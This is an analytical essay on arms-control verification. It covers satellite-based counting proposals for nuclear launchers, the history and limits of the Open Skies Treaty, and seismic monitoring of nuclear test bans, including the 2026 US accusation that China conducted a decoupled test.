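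Painted codes would serve the same purpose as New START's identifiers, but they are easy to copy. An owner could put the same code on two launchers without being caught, as long as it never showed both at once. To detect this, an observer would want to see all the launchers at several bases at the same moment, but this would also reveal the launchers' locations to an enemy.

To let the observing state count warheads, the host would remove the front cover of a missile chosen by that state and expose the re-entry vehicles to a passing satellite. New START's inspectors could use radiation detectors to check an object that the host declared non-nuclear. A satellite could not distinguish warheads from decoys this way, so the count would give only an upper bound on the nuclear warheads on that missile. This limitation matters less because New START counted re-entry vehicles whether or not they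 were nuclear, so a state that displayed decoys would only use up its own allowance.

Morić and Korda also offer a simpler option, in which each type of missile would count as carrying a fixed number of warheads. Nobody would have to open a missile, but the rule works well only if that number is the missile's maximum. Both countries currently load many missiles below capacity, so counting them as full would probably put both over the 1,550 limit even if they added no warheads. A lower number would let a state add warheads without affecting its official total.

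Unlike New START, the proposal would also cover warheads in storage. Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons and the United States about 200, and New START limited none of them. Morić and Korda suggest laying metal chains across the roads to storage sites. The chains would be too heavy for the wind to move, so radar satellites could detect when a truck had shifted them. This might reveal large transfers, though they concede that a state could still move a few weapons unnoticed. They would still want inspectors to visit sites declared free of nuclear weapons at least once.

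### The case against relying on satellites

Exposing re-entry vehicles looks like the least practical part of the plan. According to a table in the proposal's appendix, adapted from a 1996 US government brief, analysts need a resolution of about 3 centimetres to describe nuclear weapons components in detail, which includes counting equipment. Re-entry vehicles may be easier to count than those components, especially if the host cooperates. Still, 3 centimetres is about three times finer than the 10 centimetres that private analysts inferred for American spy satellites. The two governments would need to test the method on a missile with a known load before relying on it.

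The timing also creates a problem that human inspectors did not have. New START allowed inspectors to keep the front section in sight while the host moved it. A satellite passes over only briefly, and the host needs time beforehand to remove the cover safely. It could use that time to take off an extra warhead. Morić and Korda reply that the observing state would not name the missile early enough for this. But a crew with enough time to remove the cover may also have enough time to remove a warhead, and only trials could show whether any notice period would allow the first but not the second.

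If an image at 30-centimetre resolution cannot show whether a silo is loaded, an accusation will depend on a sharper image from a secret satellite, which the accuser may not want to publish. Sharper commercial satellites would help, and in 2021 the company Albedo obtained an American licence to sell images at about 10-centimetre resolution. But any other country that could afford the images would also be able to see the missile. Morić and Korda think this risk is modest because the displays would be brief and a satellite would reveal little about a warhead's construction.

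Morić and Korda are inconsistent about what their system could achieve. They say at one point that it could provide the same degree of transparency as New START. Elsewhere they say, more plausibly, that it would at first be less likely to detect violations and might approach New START's effectiveness as observers learned what normal activity looked like. New START's last years support this more cautious claim. Satellites and old data were enough for a confident judgement about large violations, and the displays might have improved the count of launchers. But the doubt in 2024 was about a small number of warheads, which is what satellites are least able to measure.

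The political case for the plan assumes that inspectors were the main obstacle. When Putin suspended the treaty, he complained that the Americans kept trying to get to Russian nuclear facilities, which is some evidence that they were. But Russia also stopped sending lists and notifications, which did not require it to admit anyone. The proposed agreement would need both, because a photograph of six launchers means little without a declaration to compare it with. Putin's offer to keep the limits for a year did not include lists or notifications. China keeps the numbers and locations of its nuclear forces secret, so it might find handing over a list harder than opening a silo.

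## Open Skies: photographs that every party may see

Under the Treaty on Open Skies, one member flies an unarmed aircraft with cameras over another member's territory, and every member can obtain copies of the pictures, whereas a satellite photograph belongs to the state that owns the satellite. President Eisenhower proposed such overflights in 1955, but the Soviet Union refused. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, partly to test Mikhail Gorbachev's promise of openness, according to *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019). Twenty-six states signed the treaty in March 1992. It took effect only in January 2002, because the Russian military feared espionage and President Yeltsin was deadlocked with his parliament.

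By 2019 the treaty had 34 members. Each had to accept a fixed number of flights a year and could make up to that many over other members. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus together. Germany, Ukraine and five other states had 12 each, and the rest had fewer.

### One observation flight

The treaty text, in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), sets out the procedure:

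1. The observing state gives at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival. It names the airfield, the aircraft, the crew and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. It notifies every other member at the same time.
2. When the aircraft lands, the host checks the covers over the cameras, which nobody can remove from inside the aircraft. It may then inspect the aircraft and its sensors.
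3. The observing state hands over a mission plan with the route. It must then wait at least 24 hours before taking off. The host has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. If the two sides still disagree after eight hours, the observing state may call off the flight without using up its quota.
4. The aircraft flies in straight lines between the points on the plan. It may not circle or cross its own path. The host's monitors are on board, normally including one at each station that controls a sensor.
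5. After the flight, the crew removes the film and seals it in front of both sides. Officials from both sides can watch the developing. The host gets a copy, and any other member may request one.

The host can insist on supplying the aircraft, in which case the observing state inspects the sensors. The host can also propose a new route, for example because of bad weather, but the new route must not put any part of its territory out of view, even areas that the military normally closes to aircraft.

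The treaty limits how much detail the sensors may capture. Ordinary cameras may not distinguish objects less than 30 centimetres apart. The limit is 50 centimetres for infrared scanners, which record heat, and three metres for radar. A camera shows finer detail from lower down, so its owner must first demonstrate the height at which it reaches the limit, and the monitors check that the aircraft stays above that height. Spitzer says that at a resolution of 30 centimetres, analysts can detect a major military vehicle but cannot recognise the antenna on a tank.

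All sensors must be commercially available to every member, and the crew may not record radio signals. The host therefore knows fairly precisely what the visitors can learn. This is close to the "demonstrable control" that Vaynman wants for instruments inside sensitive sites.

### When the host can hide things

Steps 1 and 3 both give the host warning. It learns of a flight at least 96 hours before take-off, since the 24-hour wait begins only after the visitors arrive. It can then suspend sensitive exercises, as the Congressional Research Service (2016) points out. For the last 24 hours it also knows the route, so it can concentrate on the places the cameras will pass.

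Soviet crews had only six hours to open their garages under the INF Treaty. In a day, a unit can drive its missile launchers into sheds or cover secret equipment, but it cannot hide a new runway or a row of barracks. Flights are therefore much better for recording a military build-up than for finding a few vehicles that their owner wants to hide.

### What the flights added

Members made about 400 trial flights before the treaty took effect. Some provided information about military equipment that Russia had moved east of the Urals, where inspectors under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe could not go. On later flights, members photographed nuclear missile sites and places where states stored and destroyed chemical weapons.

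By 2020 members had made more than 1,500 flights under the treaty, according to TRT World's *US says it's pulling out of Open Skies surveillance treaty*. TRT World's *Why is the Open Skies Treaty, the US just left, so important?* counts 201 American flights over Russia and Belarus. NATO members had agreed not to fly over one another, so they made most of their flights over those two countries. Russia made 42 flights a year over NATO members, including seven over the United States in 2017.

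The United States and Russia already had satellites that could photograph each other's bases. Aircraft could sometimes fly beneath clouds that blocked a satellite's view, and their pictures were easier to show to others, but the flights probably added only modestly to what the two countries knew.

States without such satellites gained much more. Poland, the Baltic states and Finland could choose which Russian bases to photograph and did not have to ask Washington for the results. In *Open Skies* (2004), a study for UNIDIR, Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues argue that the treaty put all members on an equal footing and prevented a monopoly on information.

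A state did not need its own aircraft. Germany rented a Swedish one for about €50,000 a flight, excluding the German team's salaries. One flight could photograph 30 to 50 military sites, at roughly €1,000 to €1,700 per site. Spitzer compares this with satellite pictures that could cost several thousand dollars each at short notice.

Ukraine made no observation flights over Russia before 2014. It began taking part in other members' flights there in 2015, after Russia annexed Crimea and war broke out in eastern Ukraine. In May 2014 Russia invited other members to fly over Crimea as part of their missions over Russia. They declined because accepting would have implied that Crimea was Russian. As a result, they could no longer photograph the peninsula, including the large naval base at Sevastopol, from their aircraft.

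### The odds of finding a hidden missile

While governments were still negotiating the treaty, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated how well Open Skies flights could search for banned weapons. Its report *Verification Technologies* (1991) stresses that the negotiators were mainly interested in symbolism and confidence. The report's calculations concern the harder task of finding a weapon that could be almost anywhere in the Soviet Union.

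One case concerns the SS-24, a Soviet ICBM that travelled by train. The agency assumed that an aircraft could follow 3,000 nautical miles of railway out of 68,000, which gives it about a 4% chance of passing any particular missile train. (It seems to have made a slip in converting from kilometres. The correct length is about 54,000 nautical miles, which would raise the chance to nearly 6%.)

But some trains would be in their garrisons, and analysts would have to tell the others from ordinary trains, which they might see every 50 miles or so. Analysts would also be reluctant to make a false accusation. The agency therefore guessed that a flight would have a 2% chance of finding a violation. Fifty flights, roughly a year's worth, would together have a 63% chance if they looked only for trains.

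Mobile launchers that can leave the road are harder to find. The agency imagined 50 SS-20 launchers hidden somewhere in five million square miles of accessible country. Each flight covers 1,000 miles. The aircraft photographs a wider strip, but the agency counted it as one mile to allow for launchers in woods or sheds. The chance that a flight finds at least one launcher is then

50 × 1,000 × 1 / 5,000,000 = 1%.

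It would take 229 flights to reach a 90% chance of finding a launcher. If the Soviet Union deployed the 50 launchers gradually over a year, weekly flights would have only a 22% chance of finding one before all were in place.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The treaty allowed flights of up to 5,500 kilometres from Kubinka, near Moscow, about three times the length in the calculation. At that length, each flight would have a 3% chance, and 76 flights would be enough. That is still almost two years' worth of all the flights that Russia and Belarus had to accept.

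Hiding has a much larger effect in the other direction. In another of the agency's examples, an aircraft photographs a four-mile strip and analysts find 80% of the launchers in it, as many as perfect observers would find in a strip 3.2 miles wide. If 99% of launchers reach cover before the aircraft arrives, this effective width shrinks to 0.032 miles, or about 60 metres. At that width, the 229 flights would have only about a 7% chance of finding one of the 50 launchers. With four days' notice, an owner would have a good chance of hiding most of its launchers, though it might not hide 99% of them every time.

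The agency also worked out what an observer should believe after 229 flights that find nothing. It used Bayes' rule and supposed that the observer began with these estimates:

| Launchers hidden | Chance before the flights | Chance after 229 clean flights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 31% |
| 5 | 70% | 69% |
| 50 | 5% | 1% |

The figures are rounded. The flights are strong evidence against a large hidden force, because at least one of them would probably have found it. They are almost no evidence against a force of five launchers, which had an 80% chance of escaping all 229 flights. Another analyst who initially gave 50 launchers a 30% chance would lower it to 5%.

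The agency concluded that aerial searches would contribute little unless other sources suggested where to look. The United States had searched without such clues in early 1956, when it released 516 balloons with automatic cameras to drift across the Soviet Union and China. It recovered fewer than a tenth of them. The recovered pictures covered about 8% of the two countries and were useful for maps but too coarse for military analysis.

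Satellites, informers or earlier flights can narrow the search. So can roads and railway lines, because a missile unit needs supplies. A declared deployment area is much easier to search than a whole country. But the agency warned against judging a system by how well it worked in such an area, since a cheater could keep its extra missiles elsewhere.

### Kaliningrad, Georgia and the American islands

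Russia's best-known restriction was on flights over Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania with a naval port, early-warning radars and nuclear-capable missiles. In June 2014 Russia announced that no flight could cover more than 500 kilometres over the region. Before that, flights from Kubinka had spent longer there. Other members respected the limit under protest, and in 2017 the United States formally called it a violation.

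Russia said that a single 500-kilometre flight could photograph up to 98% of the region. Spitzer thinks this would require a nearly cloudless sky and a panoramic camera flying at about 10 kilometres. By his figures for American film cameras, even good weather might not be enough. Their widest strip from high altitude was 23.2 kilometres, so a 500-kilometre flight would cover at most 11,600 of the region's 15,125 square kilometres, or 77%. An aircraft might have to fly at about 2,000 metres to get below cloud. From that height, a camera pointing straight down covered a strip only 3 kilometres wide, which would reduce the share to 10%.

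Even with the limit, observers could photograph most known bases in one flight under good conditions. The limit mainly reduced their chance of finding something they didn't already know about, especially in bad weather.

The dispute over Georgia was about where its border lay. The treaty bars flights within 10 kilometres of a non-member's border. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognised the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent. It then applied the 10-kilometre rule along its borders with them, and in May 2010 it rejected an American-Romanian flight plan that entered the zone next to Abkhazia. The other members regarded both regions as part of Georgia, a treaty member.

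This hid little from the observers, because a panoramic camera at high altitude can photograph ground well over 10 kilometres away. The political effect was much larger. Georgia responded in 2012 by refusing flights with Russian participants, and in 2018 the quarrel stopped normal flights by every member until 2019.

The United States also complied imperfectly. It opened Hawaii to flights only in 2007, and did not complete the paperwork for Guam and several other islands until 2016. After accusing Russia of violations over Kaliningrad, it limited the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and closed some airfields to overnight stops by Russian crews, though all American territory remained open to observation. Russia then closed three of its airfields to American flights.

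### Why Washington left

In 2020 the Trump administration announced that the United States was leaving the Open Skies Treaty. It argued that Russia was breaking the treaty and that American or commercial satellites could supply the same images faster and more cheaply. Senator Tom Cotton said the treaty was as irrelevant as a "VHS recorder or cassette deck".

Cost was part of the argument. The two American aircraft dated from the 1960s, and technical failures had cut short several missions. Congress had approved $222 million to replace the aircraft, a high price for pictures that American satellites could mostly provide already.

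American officials also accused Russia of using its flights to gather tactical information. Some American agencies had already worried about what Russia might collect with a digital camera it presented for approval in 2013, and Washington withheld its signature for eight months. It relented after other officials argued that a digital image with 30-centimetre resolution was equivalent to a film image with the same resolution.

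Between the United States and Russia alone, Russia plausibly gained more from the Open Skies Treaty. American satellites could already photograph Russian bases, and Russia had ratified the treaty partly because it saw a cheap source of information. But American monitors flew on the Russian missions over the United States, and the United States could obtain a copy of every picture, so it knew what Russia had seen and could prepare accordingly. The comparison also leaves out the other NATO members, which together used most of the flights that Russia and Belarus had to accept.

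Those allies had the strongest case against withdrawal. Sixteen former senior European military and defence officials signed a statement supporting the treaty. American officials said they were working on a plan to share images with partners who would lose the ones from American flights. The plan could have replaced some of the lost information, but the allies would have depended on what Washington chose to release. Russia would have had less reason to accept the images as genuine, because it would not have had its own copy or watched anyone process them.

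Washington had a fair complaint about the Kaliningrad limit. But leaving the treaty was a poor way to enforce compliance, because it also gave up access to the rest of Russia. The administration said it might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. Instead, President Putin signed a bill in June 2021 to withdraw Russia from the treaty (Isachenkov 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*).

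### What commercial satellites can replace

The American argument about satellites was stronger in 2020 than it would have been when the treaty took effect.

| | Open Skies flight | Civilian satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Detail in ordinary photographs | 30 cm | 60 cm in 2004, 30 cm by 2019, later 25 cm |
| Detail in heat images | 50 cm | 60 m from Landsat satellites in 2019 |
| Warning to the observed state | At least 24 hours with the route | None, although it can predict orbits |
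| Who processes the images | Officials from both sides | The operator alone |
| Who may see them | Member governments | Anyone who can obtain them |

The 25-centimetre figure comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group that supports arms control. Ordinary satellite photographs therefore now match the detail of those taken on the flights. In 2004, Dunay and colleagues expected a commercial radar satellite with one-metre detail to soon surpass the treaty's three-metre radar too.

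Members hardly used thermal imaging, although it seemed to give aircraft a clear advantage because it can show whether a vehicle's engine has been running. Germany was the first to acquire a thermal camera system for its aircraft, and in 2019 the members still had to agree on a procedure for approving it. Its expected resolution was 90 to 130 centimetres, far finer than Landsat's, though the treaty allowed finer still.

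Aircraft can still take ordinary photographs beneath some clouds, which satellites cannot do. Spitzer's 2019 comparison also favoured aircraft on cost for a state that wanted photographs of dozens of sites at once and could rent an aircraft, but satellite prices may have changed since then.

Joint handling of the pictures is the part of Open Skies that satellites have done least to replace. With digital cameras, inspectors from both sides watch the processing, check the copies and confirm that nobody has kept the raw data. The software is documented for all members. A satellite company, by contrast, processes its images alone and keeps its methods secret. Spitzer reports that a representative of Surrey Satellites, a British company, acknowledged in 2017 that commercial images could not match the authenticity of Open Skies images.

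A government can hardly call an Open Skies picture of its own base a forgery, because it has an identical copy. It can still dispute what the picture shows, since joint processing does not establish whether a row of trucks is there for a routine exercise or to prepare for an attack.

The treaty also restricted who could use this evidence. Members kept it confidential, even from the staff of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose 57 members included every Open Skies state. A government could show the pictures to other members in private, but not to newspapers or the UN. Commercial images, such as the photograph of the Krasnoyarsk radar that *Jane's Defence Weekly* published in 1987, are better for a public accusation.

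### The treaty in 2026

The remaining members still use the treaty. Bosnia and Herzegovina announced a German flight over its territory for 18 to 22 May 2026, with representatives from Croatia, France, the Czech Republic and Hungary, according to Avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“*. RTV Slon's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* reported plans for a Romanian flight in September with Spain, Portugal and the Benelux countries.

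These flights keep crews trained and procedures familiar, which would make it easier to expand the system again. But members can no longer fly over the United States or Russia, whose forces were the main reason for the treaty. For the May flight, Germany planned to use its Airbus A319, which it had bought and equipped for about €120 million to photograph sites far beyond the Urals.

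## Nuclear test bans: shared seismic stations and calibration

Aircraft and satellites cannot photograph a nuclear explosion several hundred metres underground, so other states have to detect it from the shaking it causes, from leaking radioactive gas, or through spies. In the early 1960s the shaking was often too faint for them to tell a test from an earthquake, which helped prevent the United States and the Soviet Union from banning nuclear tests altogether.

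### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 both governments accepted that a complete ban would require some visits to the sites of suspicious seismic readings. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington asked for seven, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not figures from seismologists. Visits that reassured one side also gave it a chance to spy. Mayhew and colleagues note that the two sides never agreed on the number. The treaty the two governments signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

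Seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes mainly by comparing the types of waves they produce. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, which produces strong compressional waves, the first to arrive. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves and surface waves. Fyen and Ringdal (1993) compared Norwegian recordings of an earthquake and a large Chinese test of May 1992. The two had similar magnitudes, but their surface waves differed so much that the events were easy to tell apart. Depth also helps, because many earthquakes start far deeper than any state could drill.

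Small earthquakes and explosions are harder to tell apart. Over thousands of kilometres an event's weaker waves fade into the background noise, and an analyst may have only the first arrival to go on. As of 1963, this left a number of events each year that could have been either.

The number of ambiguous events mattered as much as the number of inspections. In an invented example, a state conducts one secret test a year, the observer inspects randomly chosen ambiguous events, and an inspection of the right place always finds the test.

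| Ambiguous events in a year | Chance of finding the test with three inspections | With seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 7% |
| 20 | 15% | 35% |
| 10 | 30% | 70% |

With 100 ambiguous events a year, neither government's proposed number of inspections would do much to deter secret tests. Three inspections among 20 ambiguous events are more likely to catch a test than seven among 100, so better seismometers could have helped more than the four inspections in dispute. Khrushchev had also offered to allow three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet territory, but the two sides did not settle the terms.

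### From magnitude to yield

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Observers could easily detect explosions near that limit, but now they also had to measure their yield. According to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), published by the Berlin research institute SWP, allegations of cheating and mutual distrust kept the treaty from entering into force until 1990, and each country carried out another 300 or so underground tests in the meantime.

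Analysts estimate the yield of a distant test in three steps:

1. Seismometers in many places measure how far the first compressional waves move the ground.
2. Analysts correct the measurements for distance and turn them into a magnitude. An increase of one unit means ten times as much movement.
3. They convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to explosions whose yields they know.

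For Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in what is now Kazakhstan, the formula is roughly

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

A 150-kiloton test there would have a magnitude of about 6.1.

The 4.45 depends on the rock both around the bomb and deeper down. Dry, porous rock around the bomb absorbs more of its energy than hard, wet rock does. Nevada, where the United States tested, lies above hot rock that weakens passing waves, while the old, cold rock beneath Semipalatinsk transmits them well. The same bomb therefore registers a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk. American analysts knew the yields of the Nevada tests but not of the Soviet ones, so they estimated Soviet yields from the Nevada results after subtracting a correction from the Soviet magnitudes.

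Suppose the right correction is 0.35 and the analysts subtract only 0.20. Their estimate is then too high by a factor of 10^(0.15/0.75), or about 1.6. A legal test of 120 kilotons looks like one of 190 kilotons, a clear breach of the limit. With no correction at all, it would look like 350 kilotons.

Yield estimates also contain random error. If a state tested at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of the estimates would exceed the limit even with the right correction. Weapon designers can also misjudge a yield, and in 1974 the two governments agreed to overlook one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. Random errors largely cancel out over many tests, but a wrong correction pushes every estimate for a site in the same direction, so one mistake could produce twenty apparent breaches.

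As a cheap remedy, the 1974 treaty required each side to tell the other the yield, depth and location of two past tests in each geologically distinct area. But the exchange was due only on ratification, so it did not happen for sixteen years. A state could also have lied. If it had declared a 150-kiloton calibration test as 100 kilotons, a later 225-kiloton test would have looked like 150 kilotons.

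### Foreign seismometers in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' main test sites. American seismologists began recording in Kazakhstan that July and eventually had three stations in the region around Semipalatinsk.

The stations had no Soviet tests to record at first, because Moscow had suspended testing in August 1985. When it resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during Soviet tests. The stations therefore could not check compliance with the 150-kiloton limit, although more distant seismometers would have recorded a test that exceeded it.

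The stations were much more useful for calibration. Rock weakens a wave about equally in either direction, so scientists could measure absorption beneath the test site by recording distant earthquakes at a nearby station. The American teams found little background noise and recorded high-frequency waves that had travelled a long way, which suggested low absorption and supported a large correction to yield estimates. In 1987 the stations also recorded chemical explosions of about 10 to 20 tonnes, whose size both sides knew. A Soviet official could turn off a seismometer to hide the yield of a weapon, but the measurements of the rock it had made during the rest of the year would still be valid.

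Both sides had the recordings, and scientists could publish them. The agreement showed that Moscow would let foreigners put instruments near one of its most secret sites. But the Reagan administration had not negotiated the agreement and wanted to measure Soviet explosions from right beside them.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Soviet specialists helped measure an American nuclear test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American specialists did the same for a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The United States favoured a method that used an electrical cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from one end, and instruments on the surface recorded how quickly it shortened. A more powerful explosion crushes the cable faster, so analysts could work out the yield without relying on distant seismometers.

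This was far more intrusive than the 1986 stations because each side admitted foreign specialists to a weapons test. Seismometers around the world recorded the Semipalatinsk test, so analysts now had a Soviet explosion for which both governments had measured the yield and anyone could measure the magnitude. They could use it to check the correction and then reassess years of earlier tests from old recordings, which a state that had exceeded the limit in the 1970s could no longer change.

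A single calibration test still left some uncertainty in yield estimates. If its magnitude happened to be 0.05 too high or too low for its yield, a formula based on it alone would make every other estimate wrong by about 17%. The test was also little help in estimating yields at the other Soviet test site, in the Arctic, where the rock was different.

The CIA had already adopted a larger correction in 1986, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about a fifth. Reagan still made his charge of a "likely" violation the following year. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol, which let each side take measurements at the other's site when a planned test exceeded 50 kilotons and use seismic stations on the other's territory. President Bush withdrew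 the charge that year, and the treaty entered into force in December.

American experts probably began to accept a larger correction before the joint work. Many seismologists had argued for one for years, and the CIA changed its method before the first American station in Kazakhstan began recording. The stations and the experiment added evidence from the Soviet side of the border, which made it harder for officials to insist on the old figures. The end of the Cold War presumably also made the US government more willing to drop the charge.

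### A common network with national intelligence behind it

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It also provides for a permanent network of stations, which the treaty's organisation in Vienna operates with the countries that host them. Seismic stations are the largest group, and the others detect sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. According to Floyd (2026), who heads the organisation, 307 of the planned 337 facilities had been certified by February 2026.

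Member governments, not the organisation, decide whether an event was a test, and they can combine the shared recordings with their own intelligence. Once the treaty is in force, a member will be able to request an inspection based on network data, its own technical intelligence or both. At least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve the request. A government could therefore use a secret satellite to help choose where to inspect, and use the shared recordings to persuade others. With the network, smaller states also do not have to depend on Washington or Moscow for information.

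The treaty also has a cheap voluntary measure under which states can report large chemical explosions, such as mine blasts of 300 tonnes or more, so that others do not mistake them for nuclear tests and can use them to calibrate stations. A cheater could report a nuclear test as a mine blast, but doing so would draw attention to the exact place and time of the test.

No member can yet request an inspection, because the treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists them as China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed the treaty, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The stations operate anyway, and they detected all six North Korean tests. A host can still withhold data. *Alleged Violation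 of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, cites a 2020 American report that accused China of blocking the organisation's access to its seismic sensors.

The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes (half a kiloton) or more. SWP notes that the design goal was one kiloton. A state can try to make a test look smaller than 500 tonnes by "decoupling", which means exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy shakes the surrounding rock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) cites a 2012 report in which the US National Academy of Sciences found that a cavity in salt had once reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. The academy expected a factor of 20 to 40 in harder rock, which would make a one-kiloton test look like 25 to 50 tonnes.

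Hiding a test in an underground cavity is difficult. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) puts the radius of a suitable cavity for a one-kiloton explosion at about 20 metres. A long tunnel is easier to dig than a sphere, but reduces the signal by a factor of only 5 to 10. Vapour can also escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test even if nobody detects the seismic signal. Salt seals better, but Liang says that China's past tests at its Lop Nur site were in granite and other rock. The tester cannot be sure in advance how well the cavity will work, and if it works poorly, other states' seismometers would detect the test.

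### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026, US under secretary of state for arms control DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the United States accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and of using decoupling to hide them (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He added that China had been preparing for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". The United States had voiced suspicions since 2019, but Liang calls this its first direct accusation that China had broken its obligations under the 1996 treaty.

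China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno had mentioned this just before making his accusation. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that China did not comment on the seismic recordings.

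DiNanno had not given a yield for the 2020 test, but some people thought he had. In *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations*, published in the state newspaper China Daily, Zhou (2026) reported that DiNanno had put the yield in the hundreds of tons. The treaty organisation also replied to this version on the day of the speech. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) said that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test, and that closer analysis had not changed this finding.

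Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, added that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, part of the treaty network, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. The same day, Floyd confirmed that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. They were far too small for anyone to determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

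Floyd's two statements are compatible, but the first was misleadingly reassuring. The network would have found nothing resembling a test after either a small earthquake or a well-muffled nuclear explosion, so finding nothing was hardly evidence either way. The second statement was more useful because other seismologists learned from it what to examine.

### What independent seismologists could establish

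NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found the signal in its own analysis. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as in an explosion. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially in data from only one good station, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that the evidence was not "really strong".

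The wave comparison works much better where analysts can compare a signal with confirmed explosions. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) used it to separate North Korea's tests from six aftershocks. Even at a single station, the chance that an aftershock belonged with the explosions was below 0.004%. According to the paper, this result may not hold for ordinary earthquakes in the same area. China's last declared test was in 1996, and analysts have no confirmed recent explosion there to compare the signal with.

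The location is also uncertain. Yeaw placed the event at the test site, and SWP places it beneath the site. But Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, notes that the treaty organisation's coordinates for both events are more than 100 kilometres from the site's northern edge. NORSAR could not determine the location precisely, so the coordinates do not clear China.

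SWP suggests that the first event was an explosion and the second the collapse of its cavity. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) mentions the same possibility, but notes that two earthquakes could also explain the pair. By the organisation's coordinates, the events were about 59 kilometres apart. A cavity collapses at the site of the explosion, so SWP's explanation works only if at least one of the locations is badly wrong, which is possible with signals this weak.

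Estimates of the yield also depend on whether China decoupled the test. According to SWP, the State Department puts the apparent yield at about 10 tonnes, which would mean an actual yield of 200 to 400 tonnes with decoupling. The Semipalatinsk formula gives about 5 tonnes for a magnitude of 2.75, or about 16 tonnes with a magnitude correction of 0.35 for rock like Nevada's. Analysts fitted the formula to much larger explosions, but these results suggest that 10 tonnes is reasonable for an explosion in solid rock.

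SWP then argues that 200 to 400 tonnes is too large for the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments, and so suggests a nuclear test. This argument is nearly circular, because the yield is that large only if China muffled the explosion, and the main reason to think it did is the belief that this was a secret nuclear test. Without a cavity to muffle the explosion, 10 tonnes of chemical explosive would be enough to produce the seismic signal, about as much as the American and Soviet scientists set off in Kazakhstan in 1987.

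The test's size also affects how much the alleged violation would matter. The National Academy's report said that tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tonnes and one kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. China has conducted only 45 known tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so it has more to learn from small ones.

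Kitov searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals that resemble those of earlier events nearby. He found 30 small candidate events in an area slightly larger than France. Most occurred during working hours and in places with known activity, which suggested mining and other industry. He did not identify a nuclear test. The method can miss an explosion in a new place because, at these distances, it usually works only if an earlier event occurred within several kilometres. Kitov compared the signals with those of events that the network had catalogued since 2003, which do not include China's declared tests. According to a 2020 report cited by Liang, recordings of past tests could help the network detect new tests with yields of a few tonnes at the same site.

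Thirty events in three days is a rate of more than 3,500 a year. If only one in a hundred looked like a test at a single station, an analyst who searched the records for suspicious signals would find about 36 every year. The strength of the seismic evidence therefore depends on how Washington came to choose this event. A matching signal would be fairly strong confirmation if an intercepted message or an informer had already pointed to 22 June 2020, but much weaker if analysts started with the seismic records. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), a Californian earthquake-safety group, guesses that machine learning is one reason the event has resurfaced, which would fit the second possibility. Washington has not published enough to show how it found the event. Yeaw told the Geneva conference on 23 February that he believed "more will be coming".

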